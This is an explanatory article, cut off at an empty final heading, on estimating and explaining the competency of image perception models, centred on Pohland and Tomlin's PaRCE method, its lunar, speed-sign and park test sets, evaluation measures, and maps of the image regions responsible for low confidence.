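# Explaining why a perception model is incompetent by locating the image regions responsible

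## Why a confidence score for the whole image is not enough

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, here camera images, into labels or estimates that another system acts on. Robots use such models to judge terrain, read signs and spot obstacles. With each label, a model usually outputs a confidence score, a single number for the whole image that should be low when the label is likely to be wrong. Some researchers now also want a map of the image that marks the regions responsible for a low score, so that a planner or a human operator can respond to the actual problem.

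Suppose a lunar rover's perception model was trained on images of an empty moon. The model can tell smooth ground from bumpy ground, and the inside of a crater from its edge. Then an astronaut walks into view. No training image contained a person, so the model's label for this image deserves little trust. Sara Pohland and Claire Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the central papers on this question. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), they simulated this case and compared what a rover can do with different amounts of information about it.

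With only one low score for the whole image, the rover is limited to crude responses such as stopping, backing away or calling for help. In one version, the simulated rover reversed for a second and turned for a second whenever the score fell below 0.8. This prevented most collisions, but the rover reached its goal in only 10% of trials. The score can be just as low when the astronaut stands well to the side of the rover's path as when she stands in the middle of it.

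A map lets the planner avoid the doubtful regions. The planner generates 128 possible paths, lays each one over the map, discards any that cross a region below the threshold and takes the best of the rest. If no paths remain, the rover still reverses and turns, but it can turn away from the doubtful region. The map also helps a human operator, who can quickly understand a picture with the astronaut marked but would have to search the whole frame if told only that confidence had dropped to 0.15.

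### What goes into a low score

Most image classifiers compute their confidence with the softmax function. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the final values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raw outputs of 6, 1 and 0 for smooth ground, bumpy ground and crater edge become roughly 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. Softmax confidence is the largest of these values, here 0.991.

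Softmax divides the full probability among the classes in the training set, with no option for "none of these". If those classes are all kinds of terrain, an image of an astronaut is still classified as terrain, often with nearly all the probability on one kind. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) found softmax scores at or close to one for correct predictions, wrong predictions and images of unfamiliar things. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before softmax, made almost no difference on the lunar images.

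Part of the difficulty is that a prediction can be doubtful for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as from sensor noise or overlapping classes. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, give the example of a red-or-blue classifier that receives something purple. More training will not resolve this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more data could reduce it. Rajendran and LeVine created epistemic uncertainty by deleting 95% of the training images for five of the ten classes in a standard photo collection. On those five classes, softmax confidence no longer accurately predicted the network's performance.

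The astronaut is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the images a model trained on and the images it receives in use. An image from the same distribution as the training set is in-distribution; any other is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The line between distribution shift and epistemic uncertainty is a little arbitrary, since training on a few thousand pictures of astronauts would presumably help the rover too. The distinction is useful because methods that cope with ordinary uncertainty often fail on OOD images. In the lunar tests, an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, was the best method at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet Pohland and Tomlin found that it often gave OOD images higher scores than in-distribution images the network got wrong.

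Competency is the probability that a model's prediction for a given image is correct, taking every source of uncertainty into account. A competency score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates this probability or, more often, a lower bound on it.

A more accurate score would help, but even a perfect one would not give the rover enough information to choose an action. A score of 0.2 could result from glare over the whole image, an astronaut at the left edge, or a ladder dead ahead, and each calls for a different response. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) start from this problem in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*. They say that research on uncertainty and OOD detection had produced many ways to establish that something is wrong with an input, but very little on why.

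Rajendran and LeVine, who worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, introduced the term "competence" to this research. They defined it as the probability that a model's error stays below a tolerance the user chooses. This is slightly broader than ordinary confidence, which is the special case where any wrong label counts as an error and any right one does not. They stated that they did not try to explain why a model was or wasn't competent on a given input. Pohland and Tomlin credit them with the concept and take up that question.

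The same vocabulary was in use in American defence research. In January 2019 DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. DARPA said that autonomous systems give their human partners no real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting makes their competency fluctuate. DARPA's *CAML*, the page for the now-completed programme, uses the term much more broadly, to include the conditions under which a system learned its abilities and the situations its strategies suit. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced one project under the programme, on robots that build competency models of their own perception algorithms. Rajendran and LeVine thank their laboratory's internal research fund and not DARPA, so the shared word may reflect a common concern more than a common origin.

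### Unfamiliar regions and responsible regions

Single pixels are noisy, so most of the methods first use a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into segments, groups of adjoining, similar pixels that are each treated as one region. Pohland and Tomlin use an algorithm by Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher, which is fast and needs no training. The resulting map looks much like a saliency map, an image showing how much each pixel matters to some output of a model, except that the output here is competency instead of the predicted class used in most published saliency maps.

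A region can score high on such a map for two different reasons, and the literature tends to use the same phrase, regions "contributing to low competency", for both.

An *unfamiliar region* is a part of the image whose content was absent from the training images. A person who has seen both the image and the training set can mark it by hand. A *responsible region* is a part of the image whose change would raise the competency score. A person can't identify it just by looking at the image, because it depends on how the score responds to changes.

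The unfamiliar part of an image is often also the part that lowers the competency score. The astronaut is new to the model, and painting her out would probably raise the score again. But an unfamiliar region can leave the score unchanged, and a familiar one can affect it. In the park images described below, gravel is unfamiliar, but it looks so much like dirt and short grass that the best methods in Pohland and Tomlin's comparison tended to give it low unfamiliarity scores. If the network treats gravel as dirt, the gravel may not be lowering the competency score at all. When a network had never seen a 20 km/h speed limit sign, the method that measures how strongly the competency score responds to each pixel often put more weight on the 0 than on the 2. The score seems to depend on the 0 even though the network knows that digit from almost every other speed limit sign in Germany.

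For steering, the unfamiliar region matters most, because a rover should keep clear of an astronaut whether or not the score depends on her. An engineer who wants to know why the score dropped needs the responsible region. The distinction also affects how to read the evidence, because Pohland and Tomlin test their maps against hand-drawn labels of unfamiliar pixels. A method that correctly picked out the 0 as the region the score depends on would do worse on this test. Nobody has comparable labels for responsibility, and it isn't obvious how to draw them.

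### The three test cases

Most of the results on competency maps come from three image datasets that Pohland and Tomlin assembled. They were interested in outdoor robots, and they explain in *PaRCE* that existing datasets suited this purpose badly because those for distribution shift mostly show animals, objects or handwritten digits, and those for anomaly detection come from factories and hospitals.

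The lunar set comes from a simulator that the Applied Physics Laboratory built. The training images contain only the lunar surface, the sky and shadows. The test images add astronauts and human-made structures, and all of their pixels count as unfamiliar. Of the three sets, this is the cleanest test of finding new objects against a plain background, though some of the structures are dark and blend into the shadows.

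The second set consists of photographs of German speed limit signs. The network trained on signs for 30 km/h and higher, and the test set adds signs for 20 km/h. The network has no output for "20", so it gets every such sign wrong. Only the digit 2 counts as unfamiliar. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it fills roughly 3 or 4% of a typical picture. It also looks a lot like a 3, which the network has often seen, and Pohland and Tomlin concede that parts of the background may well be less familiar to the model than the digit. The set is therefore a slightly unfair test of finding unfamiliar *content*. It is closer to a test of whether a method can notice that a familiar-looking shape stands for a new class.

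The third set consists of photographs of a park. The training images show forested and grassy areas, and the test images include the area around a pavilion, which was absent from training. The unfamiliar part is a whole section of the scene, with paving, gravel and a building. The photographs are also so cluttered that the segmentation algorithm often divides them in odd ways.

All three sets rest on the assumption that something in a particular part of the image causes the trouble. To study cases where that assumption fails, Pohland and Tomlin also altered copies of the ordinary images, changing brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation across the whole frame. The people who chose the test cases also designed several of the methods being tested, which is normal in machine learning but is a reason to want results from other researchers.

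### How to read the measures

We can illustrate all the later measures with a made-up competency map of 100 pixels, of which 20 show an astronaut and 80 show the moon.

| Competency on the map | Unfamiliar pixels | Familiar pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 56 |

Someone first has to choose a threshold. If the system flags every pixel below 0.5, it flags 16 astronaut pixels and 8 moon pixels. Unfamiliar pixels are called "positives" and familiar ones "negatives".

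- True positive rate (TPR): the share of unfamiliar pixels that the system flags, 16 of 20, or 80%.
- True negative rate (TNR): the share of familiar pixels that it leaves alone, 72 of 80, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, 16 of 24, or 67%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV): the share of unflagged pixels that really are familiar, 72 of 76, or 95%.

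Overall accuracy is 88%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 80%. Accuracy is even more misleading when the unfamiliar region is smaller. If that region filled only 4% of the pixels, roughly as on the speed limit signs, flagging nothing would be 96% accurate. The PPV also falls as the region shrinks. At 4%, with the TPR still at 80% and the TNR at 90%, only a quarter of the flagged pixels would be unfamiliar. A low PPV on the speed limit signs is therefore partly due to the small digit, whatever the method.

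The other measures don't need a fixed threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pixel has lower competency than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. In the example it is 0.93.

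The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positives is a stricter test. It is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, here 19 of 20. The threshold has to go above 0.7, and 24 of the 80 familiar pixels then fall below it, so the rate is 30%. For a planner, this is roughly the share of harmless ground it must give up to be nearly sure of avoiding the astronaut.

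The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the table, 80% of the unfamiliar pixels and 10% of the familiar ones have a competency of 0.4 or lower, and this gap of 0.70 is the widest. Pohland and Tomlin seem to count only gaps in the right direction. One scoring method in *PaRCE* has a KS distance of 0.00 even though its AUROC of 0.23 means it ranked the images mostly backwards.

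The same measures work for whole images, with a misclassified or OOD image as the positive, but they can lead to different conclusions. On the lunar images, softmax confidence has a mediocre but seemingly usable AUROC of 0.76 for telling OOD images from correctly classified ones, yet its false positive rate at 95% true positives is 1.00. Pohland and Tomlin explain that many OOD images get scores just as high as the correctly classified ones, so a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images also flags every correctly classified image. A rover that relied on this threshold to detect astronauts would also back away from the scenes it had classified correctly.

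## How a model's competency on an image is estimated

Softmax values only make sense as probabilities for images like those the network trained on. Competency has no such condition. For an image X, we can write it as

P(correct | X)

where the vertical bar means "given". To estimate it, researchers combine the classifier's own probabilities with a measure of how well the image matches the training set.

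### The lower bound

Let D stand for the event that X is in-distribution. The model can give a correct label to an in-distribution image or to an OOD one, and the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(correct | X) = P(correct | X, D) × P(D | X) + P(correct | X, not D) × P(not D | X)

The classifier's outputs can serve as an estimate of P(correct | X, D), since it learned only from in-distribution images. A separate method has to supply P(D | X). The training data offer no way to estimate P(correct | X, not D), so Pohland and Tomlin leave out the OOD case altogether. It can't be negative, which makes the rest a lower bound:

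P(correct | X) ≥ P(correct | X, D) × P(D | X)

The bound leaves out the chance that the model labels an OOD image correctly. Suppose the probability that an image is in-distribution is 0.3, and the model would be right with probability 0.95 if it were. The bound is then 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285. If the model would be right with probability 0.8 when the image is OOD, its true competency is 0.285 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.845. If the model's accuracy on the OOD image is only 0.2, its true competency is 0.425. The bound can be far too low for unfamiliar images, but becomes nearly exact as the probability that the image is in-distribution approaches 1.

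The bound is tight for the speed limit signs, because the network gets every 20 km/h sign wrong. For the lunar images, it can be far below the true probability that the label is right. Smooth ground is still smooth with an astronaut at the edge of the picture, so the network may well label it correctly. For a rover, at least, underestimating competency is the safer error, because it leads to detours rather than collisions.

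Rajendran and LeVine's 2019 ALICE score (Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation) also splits competence by whether the image is in-distribution and sets the out-of-distribution term to zero. Unlike Pohland and Tomlin's estimate, which counts only the exact label, ALICE accounts for the user's tolerance for error. If someone designing a sign reader accepted 70 km/h for an 80 km/h sign, the score would include the probabilities of both classes.

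### What the probability refers to

Jörg Martin (2025) objected to the definition itself in *Review of "PaRCE"*, an open review of the preprint that Pohland and Tomlin posted in December 2024. Martin, who works at Germany's national metrology institute, thought the overall idea valid and important, but wrote that the formula for competency does not make sense. Once we fix the image, the predicted class is fixed too, and so is the true class if each image has only one. Whether they match is then also fixed, so nothing random remains for the probability to describe. He made the same complaint about the lower bound, and said he could not judge the score without a thorough revision of the method section.

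Martin seems right about the notation, but we can fix the problem by reading the probability as applying to a group of images that the estimator treats as similar. If 1,000 images all receive a score of 0.8, and the score is an accurate estimate of competency, the model should label about 800 of them correctly, which we can check.

The true probability that an image is in-distribution, P(D | X), depends partly on how often the rover encounters unfamiliar scenes. Suppose 2% of in-distribution images and 40% of OOD images get the same score from an estimator as the rover's current image. If one image in 100 is OOD, the probability that the current image is in-distribution is about 0.83. If half of all images are OOD, as they might be near a busy lunar base, the probability is about 0.05. The estimators below don't take this rate as an input, so their values for P(D | X) are better read as measures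 of how typical an image is.

### A score based on distances

In July 2024 Pohland and Tomlin estimated both factors from the network's feature vector, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the class outputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, to the feature vectors and calibrate it. Its probability for the predicted class is the estimate of P(correct | X, D).
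2. Model the training images' feature vectors as a mixture of Gaussians, with one cloud of points per class.
3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance from its feature vector to each cloud.
4. Feed these distances to another logistic regression, whose output is the estimate of P(D | X).
5. Multiply the two estimates.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the shape of each cloud. Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point two units from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 along the wide direction and 4 along the narrow one. An astronaut image should be far from every terrain cloud, provided the network's features reflect the astronaut's presence.

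This procedure is close to ALICE. Rajendran and LeVine estimated P(D | X) with a survival function, which gives the probability that an in-distribution image would lie at least as far out as this one. A survival function needs only in-distribution data, while a logistic regression also needs examples of OOD images. Pohland and Tomlin don't say where these came from in their description of the method. The choice could matter because a boundary fitted using OOD images of astronauts might be in the wrong place for images of ladders.

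Multiplying the factors also hides information. A score of 0.4 can mean that the image is familiar but ambiguous (0.4 × 1), or that the label would be certain if the image were familiar (1 × 0.4). Pohland and Tomlin list this among the limits of their work and suggest separating the sources of uncertainty. A system that stored both factors could already tell the two cases apart.

### PaRCE

Four months later Pohland and Tomlin replaced both estimates. Their method, PaRCE (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation), uses the softmax confidence as P(correct | X, D). For P(D | X), they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. The reconstruction loss measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images. An autoencoder trained only on images of an empty moon should rebuild craters well and astronauts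 badly.

They then run the autoencoder on a holdout set, made up of in-distribution images that the classifier did not train on. For each class *c*, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the losses and assume that the losses follow a Gaussian distribution. If a new image has loss ℓ, its in-distribution probability for class *c* is

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ) / σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the same constant for all classes. PaRCE averages this over the classes, weighting each class by its softmax value, and multiplies the average by the softmax confidence.

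In an invented example, every class has a mean loss of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.004, z is −3, and the softmax confidence is 0.9. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image with a loss of 0.022, the term (ℓ − 2μ) / σ is −4.5, and subtracting z gives −1.5. The in-distribution probability is 1 − Φ(−1.5), or 0.93, and the competency score is 0.9 × 0.93, about 0.84. A second image with the same softmax confidence but a loss of 0.035 gives 1.75 instead of −1.5, so its in-distribution probability and competency score are both about 0.04.

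The method is slightly circular. The weights in the average are softmax values, which are calculated on the assumption that the image is in-distribution, yet here they help determine whether it is. In practice, if the image shows an astronaut, the method mostly compares the autoencoder's loss with the usual losses for the terrain the classifier mistook her for.

### Why the class mean appears twice

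The 2 in PaRCE's formula is there because the derivation subtracts μ twice, whereas a standard score, (ℓ − μ) / σ, subtracts it once. Pohland and Tomlin want to know whether the image's loss falls within the lowest N% of losses for its class, with the cutoff at μ + zσ. They subtract this cutoff from the image's loss, which subtracts μ once. They then calculate the probability that a random loss from the class exceeds the difference, and converting that random loss to a standard normal variable subtracts μ again.

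With the numbers above, the cutoff is 0.02 − 0.012 = 0.008. A loss of 0.022 exceeds it by 0.014, and the formula gives the probability that an ordinary loss is larger than 0.014. This comparison is odd because the cutoff has been subtracted from one loss but not the other. Taken literally, z = −3 would also mean that only the lowest 0.1% of losses count as normal.

If there were only one class, the extra mean would not matter, because the choice of z can cancel it. The in-distribution probability falls to one half when the loss reaches 2μ + zσ, which is 0.028 in the example, or two standard deviations above the mean. Setting z to −5 would turn the formula into an ordinary survival function, which would be too strict because it averages only 0.5 over in-distribution images. Raising z to −3 gives these images two standard deviations of leeway.

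With several classes, a single value of z can't cancel the extra mean for all of them. The table gives the loss at which the in-distribution probability falls to one half for three invented classes, each with a mean loss of 0.02.

| Class | Standard deviation | PaRCE's formula, z = −3 | Mean subtracted once, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ground | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Bumpy ground | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
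| Crater edge | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

Subtracting the mean once gives every class the same leeway of two standard deviations. PaRCE's formula gives bumpy ground seven standard deviations, although that class's losses vary the least. For crater edges, the formula assigns an in-distribution probability of 0.5 to a loss below the class average, so a typical crater edge would get only 0.31. An astronaut image with a loss of 0.030 would get 0.98 if the classifier labelled it bumpy ground and 0.04 if it labelled it a crater edge.

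Changing z moves every class by the same number of standard deviations, so it can correct scores that are too high or too low overall but not these differences between classes. Using a separate z for each class could correct them, as could removing the extra mean. The effect on PaRCE in practice depends on how much the ratio of mean to standard deviation varies between real classes.

### Calibration

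Pohland and Tomlin search in steps of 0.05 for the z that brings the average competency score on the holdout set closest to the classifier's accuracy on that set. If the classifier labels 90% of the holdout images correctly, the scores should average about 0.9.

Matching the average score to the model's accuracy is a weak requirement. If the accuracy is 0.9, giving every image a score of 0.9 would also meet it. A lower bound on each image's competency should average no more than the accuracy, and usually less, so calibration turns PaRCE from a lower bound into an estimate that will be too high for some images and too low for others.

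The larger difficulty is that the holdout set contains no unfamiliar images, so it can't be used to determine how low an astronaut image should score. Instead, z depends on how overconfident softmax is on ordinary images. If softmax confidence on the holdout set averages 0.97 while accuracy is 0.90, the in-distribution probability has to average about 0.93 to make up the difference. If softmax confidence and reconstruction loss are also unrelated, the loss figures from the example give a z of about −2.95, and an image with a loss of 0.035 gets an in-distribution probability of 0.04.

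If the classifier improves to 96.5% accuracy while softmax confidence still averages 0.97, the in-distribution probability has to average more than 0.99, which raises z to about −1.35. The same image, rebuilt just as badly by the same autoencoder, now scores 0.46. If average softmax confidence were no higher than accuracy, z would rise to the upper limit of the search, and PaRCE would hardly respond to unfamiliar images. Calibrating with a small held-out set of images known to be unfamiliar would guard against this, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar content in that set.

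### Comparison with eleven other methods

Pohland and Tomlin tested PaRCE against eleven other methods on the lunar, speed limit and park images. Softmax confidence and temperature scaling are the simplest. Ensembles use predictions from several networks, while Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it on each pass. Energy, ODIN, OpenMax and DICE mostly revise the classifier's overconfident outputs. KL-Matching, the Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) measure how far an image is from the training data. The comparison leaves out ALICE and the distance-based score of July 2024, so it doesn't show whether PaRCE improved on them.

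The table gives the AUROC of six of the twelve methods for distinguishing correctly classified images from misclassified in-distribution images ("Errors") and from out-of-distribution images ("OOD").

| Method | Lunar: errors | Lunar: OOD | Signs: errors | Signs: OOD | Park: errors | Park: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
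| Ensemble | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| k-NN | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

PaRCE is clearly the best at detecting OOD images on the moon. At the threshold that catches 95% of them, it flags 8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 37% for k-NN, the next best. In the park, its AUROC is only slightly higher than those of k-NN and the Mahalanobis distance, but its false positive rate is 3%, well below 10% for k-NN and 27% for the Mahalanobis distance.

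PaRCE is worse at finding ordinary mistakes. On the lunar images, its AUROC is lower than that of ensembles and of plain softmax, which is one of its two factors. On the park images, it does little better than chance, and six of the eleven other methods do better. Multiplying by the in-distribution probability seems to worsen the ranking here, presumably because some scenes are hard to reconstruct but easy to classify. However, to catch 95% of the mistakes on the lunar images, softmax has to flag every correctly classified image too, while PaRCE flags 59% of them and ensembles only 28%.

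On the speed limit signs, PaRCE has the same AUROC as softmax in both comparisons and the same 18% false positive rate on OOD signs, so the autoencoder brings no benefit there. PaRCE takes a modest 0.02 to 0.09 seconds per image, but softmax takes only 0.0001 seconds. Ensembles take between 0.05 and 1.5 seconds, and dropout takes up to 6.8.

Pohland and Tomlin also compared misclassified images with OOD ones, but some of the reported figures can't be right. For ensembles on the lunar images, they report a KS distance of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.78. If the cumulative distributions of two groups are never more than 0.01 apart, their AUROC can't exceed 0.51. The reported AUROCs are almost the same as those for correctly classified against OOD images, so they may come from comparing OOD images with all in-distribution images, most of which were classified correctly. The KS distances look more trustworthy.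 By that measure, PaRCE is far ahead on the lunar images (0.71, against 0.29 for k-NN) and narrowly ahead on the park images. On the sign images its KS distance is only 0.07, well behind the Mahalanobis distance at 0.38.

### How far these tests support a competency score

The comparison groups all OOD images together, whether or not the classifier labelled them correctly. A method does well by giving them all low scores, even though an OOD image that the classifier labels reliably should have a high competency score. This doesn't affect the results on the speed limit signs, where every OOD label is wrong. On the lunar images, an AUROC of 0.99 is strong evidence that PaRCE detects astronauts and buildings, but much weaker evidence that it estimates how often the classifier is right about the ground around them.

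The tests also do not show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a correct label. The AUROC, the KS distance and the false positive rate at 95% true positives depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and leave all three measures unchanged. Pohland and Tomlin present PaRCE's probabilities as a main advantage over the other methods, whose values are somewhat arbitrary. A direct test would group new images by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. Pohland and Tomlin compared scores across images altered to give high, medium or low accuracy, but they used the same three measures.

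For the same reason, these results barely test the assumption that losses are Gaussian. Within one class, replacing the Gaussian curve with another falling curve would change the in-distribution probabilities but keep the images in the same order. The order of the final scores could change only between images whose softmax confidence also differed. The shape of the curve matters a good deal for a rover that stops whenever the score is below a fixed threshold. Reconstruction losses can't be negative, and a few difficult scenes could easily give them a long upper tail. Under the invented figures, a loss of 0.036 is four standard deviations above the mean and gets an in-distribution probability of 0.02. If one in 50 ordinary crater views has a loss like that, the rover will stop repeatedly for ordinary craters.

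### Reconstruction loss as a stand-in for familiarity

PaRCE also assumes that an image the autoencoder reconstructs badly is unfamiliar to the classifier. Pohland and Tomlin argue that the autoencoder's encoder, the half that compresses the image, mirrors the classifier's architecture, and that this ties the classifier's feature vector directly to the autoencoder's compressed one. This would be convincing if the two networks shared their weights. If they share only an architecture, the reconstruction loss reflects what the autoencoder learned from the same images rather than what the classifier learned.

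The autoencoder also has to preserve whatever it needs to reconstruct the scene, while the classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help separate its classes. Dense foliage may be easy to recognise as forest but almost impossible to reconstruct leaf by leaf. Using a separate mean for each class accounts for this when the whole class is hard to reconstruct, but not when only a few of its images are. Conversely, a blank grey panel is easy to reconstruct even if no training image contained one.

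The results fit this account fairly well. In the lunar and park images, the unfamiliar content changes the appearance of the scene, and PaRCE detects it more reliably than distances between feature vectors do. A 20 km/h sign has the same red ring, white disc and black strokes as every other sign in the training set. Only its class is new, so the autoencoder can probably rebuild it about as well as the others. The in-distribution probability then stays high, so softmax confidence determines the score. This would explain why the two methods tie on the signs. It is also a problem for PaRCE's regional version, which applies the same approach to one segment at a time.

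## Explaining low confidence is different from explaining a prediction

Most methods for explaining an image classifier show which pixels did most to raise the score of the class it chose. The same algorithms can often produce a map of low competency, but that map explains the model's competency score instead of the class score.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a set of values, one per input feature, that give each feature's contribution to a function's output. An uncertainty explanation also has one value per feature, but the values give contributions to the model's uncertainty. When the features are pixels, a prediction explanation attributes the predicted class's score to the pixels, while a competency explanation attributes P(correct | X), or a score that estimates it, to them.

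The competency score of Pohland and Tomlin is the product C = p × q, where p is the class probability for an in-distribution image and q the probability that the image is in-distribution. If x is the brightness of one pixel, the product rule gives

∂C/∂x = q × ∂p/∂x + p × ∂q/∂x

A gradient-based prediction explanation would show only ∂p/∂x, or the gradient of the raw score behind p. Nothing in it corresponds to ∂q/∂x. We can also work out how much each term counts. If p and q are logistic functions of two underlying scores, u and v, the derivative becomes

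∂C/∂x = C × [(1 − p) × ∂u/∂x + (1 − q) × ∂v/∂x]

Each factor is weighted by how far it falls below 1. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, the weights are 0.05 and 0.80, so the map mostly shows what makes the image look unfamiliar.

### Two maps of one image

Suppose a lunar image has a crater rim on the left and an astronaut on the right, and the classifier labels it "crater edge". Suppose also that the class probability depends only on the rim, and the in-distribution probability depends only on the astronaut.

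| Change to the image | Class probability | In-distribution probability | Competency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Paint out the rim | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Paint out the astronaut | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A prediction explanation marks the rim, because painting it out lowers the class probability by 0.40, and leaves the astronaut blank. A map of responsible regions marks the astronaut, because painting her out raises the competency score by 0.67. It leaves the rim blank, since painting that out would only make the score worse. The two maps don't have a single pixel in common. (A map that ignored the direction of each effect would still mark the rim faintly.)

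An operator who saw only the prediction explanation could easily be misled, because the rim is where a crater-edge detector should get its evidence, and the map would seem to confirm the label. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns more generally that explaining a prediction the model is very unsure of may give users false confidence in that prediction.

The maps can also coincide. Suppose there is no astronaut, and the rim is the evidence for the label but is so worn that the network gives 0.55 to crater edge and 0.45 to bumpy ground. If q is 1 and changes to the rim don't affect q, C equals p and the two gradient maps are identical.

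Wang, Duell and colleagues build this overlap into their method. They train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the classifier's features, then multiply each input feature's reconstruction error by its importance to the prediction. In one example, a lung cancer model wrongly predicts cancer for a 71-year-old man, and the yes-or-no feature "Smoker" contributes 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.916. An oncologist commented that the model needed to know how much the man smoked. The weighting makes sense for a table of patient data, where an odd value in a column the model ignores is unlikely to matter. But in the lunar image, the astronaut's importance to the prediction is zero, so she would contribute nothing to the uncertainty however badly the decoder reconstructed her.

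*VOICE* (2024) takes almost the opposite view and attributes the uncertainty to the features that a prediction explanation leaves out. This works better for the astronaut, who is outside the region that explains the label. But the sky and most of the ground are also outside it, so the leftover region contains the cause without locating it. The worn rim is a cause inside the explanation, so the leftover region excludes it.

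### What "why is the model unsure?" can mean

Someone who asks this about an image may want the answer to any of three questions:

- Which region is unfamiliar?
- Which region lowers the competency score?
- Between which classes does the model hesitate?

The answers can differ even for one image. With the worn rim, no region is unfamiliar, the rim lowers the score, and the model's prediction is split between crater edge and bumpy ground. With the astronaut, the prediction is barely split, since the model gives 0.95 to one class.

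Much of the same mathematics can be used for all of them. Shapley values, for example, divide a number among input features by averaging each feature's effect over combinations of the others. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the choice of number determines which aspect of uncertainty the result explains. Researchers have used Shapley values to attribute prediction errors, the widths of prediction intervals and the variance of predictions. A heat map labelled only "uncertainty" could therefore show how features contribute to any of several quantities.

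### Regions that could belong to two classes

Hesitation between classes can also be located in an image. *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) defines an "insecurity" as an image region together with a pair of classes it could belong to. One example is a photograph of a pelagic cormorant, a black seabird. Its black legs and fan-shaped tail could also belong to a common raven or a white-necked raven, so that region and those two species form an insecurity, even though the network labels the whole image as neither species.

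The method has four steps:

1. For each class, compute a map of how much each location contributes to that class's score.
2. Compute another map for a difficulty score, which is high when the network is likely to be wrong.
3. At each location, find the three classes with the largest contributions. Any two classes that appear together at some location form a candidate pair.
4. For each pair, multiply the two class maps by the difficulty map and keep the locations above a threshold.

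The product is large only where both classes have strong support and the difficulty score is high. Wang and Vasconcelos tested the regions on photographs of 200 bird species, with annotations describing each part of the bird. A part counted as ambiguous if two species had similar descriptions for it. They also showed regions to crowd workers, who had to pick the two confusable classes from five. The workers agreed with the algorithm on 51.9% of its regions and on 26.3% of random crops of the same size. Random guessing would find the right pair 10% of the time, so the workers could apparently sometimes guess which species were alike without seeing the most ambiguous part.

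On a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, the difficulty map added little to what the class maps achieved alone. The overlap between the algorithm's regions and the annotated ones averaged 23.8% with the difficulty map and 23.3% without it. This difference is smaller than the reported variation between runs, although Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that the difficulty map is important.

Multiplying by the class maps also makes the method unsuitable for finding objects like the astronaut in the lunar example. She contributes nothing to any class score, so the class maps and the product are blank where she stands. The difficulty map alone might mark her if the difficulty score responded to unfamiliar content.

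That map is already close to a competency explanation. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, generalized the idea by attributing a confidence score to image regions and combining the resulting map with class maps in several ways. One combination marks regions that support the label and make the classifier confident. Another marks what distinguishes the predicted class from an alternative the user names. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried to explain a model's lack of competency in a prediction. This claim seems too strong, though Wang and Vasconcelos mainly used the confidence map to build the combined maps, and they were interested in ambiguous images of known classes rather than unfamiliar ones.

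### Dividing uncertainty among the classes

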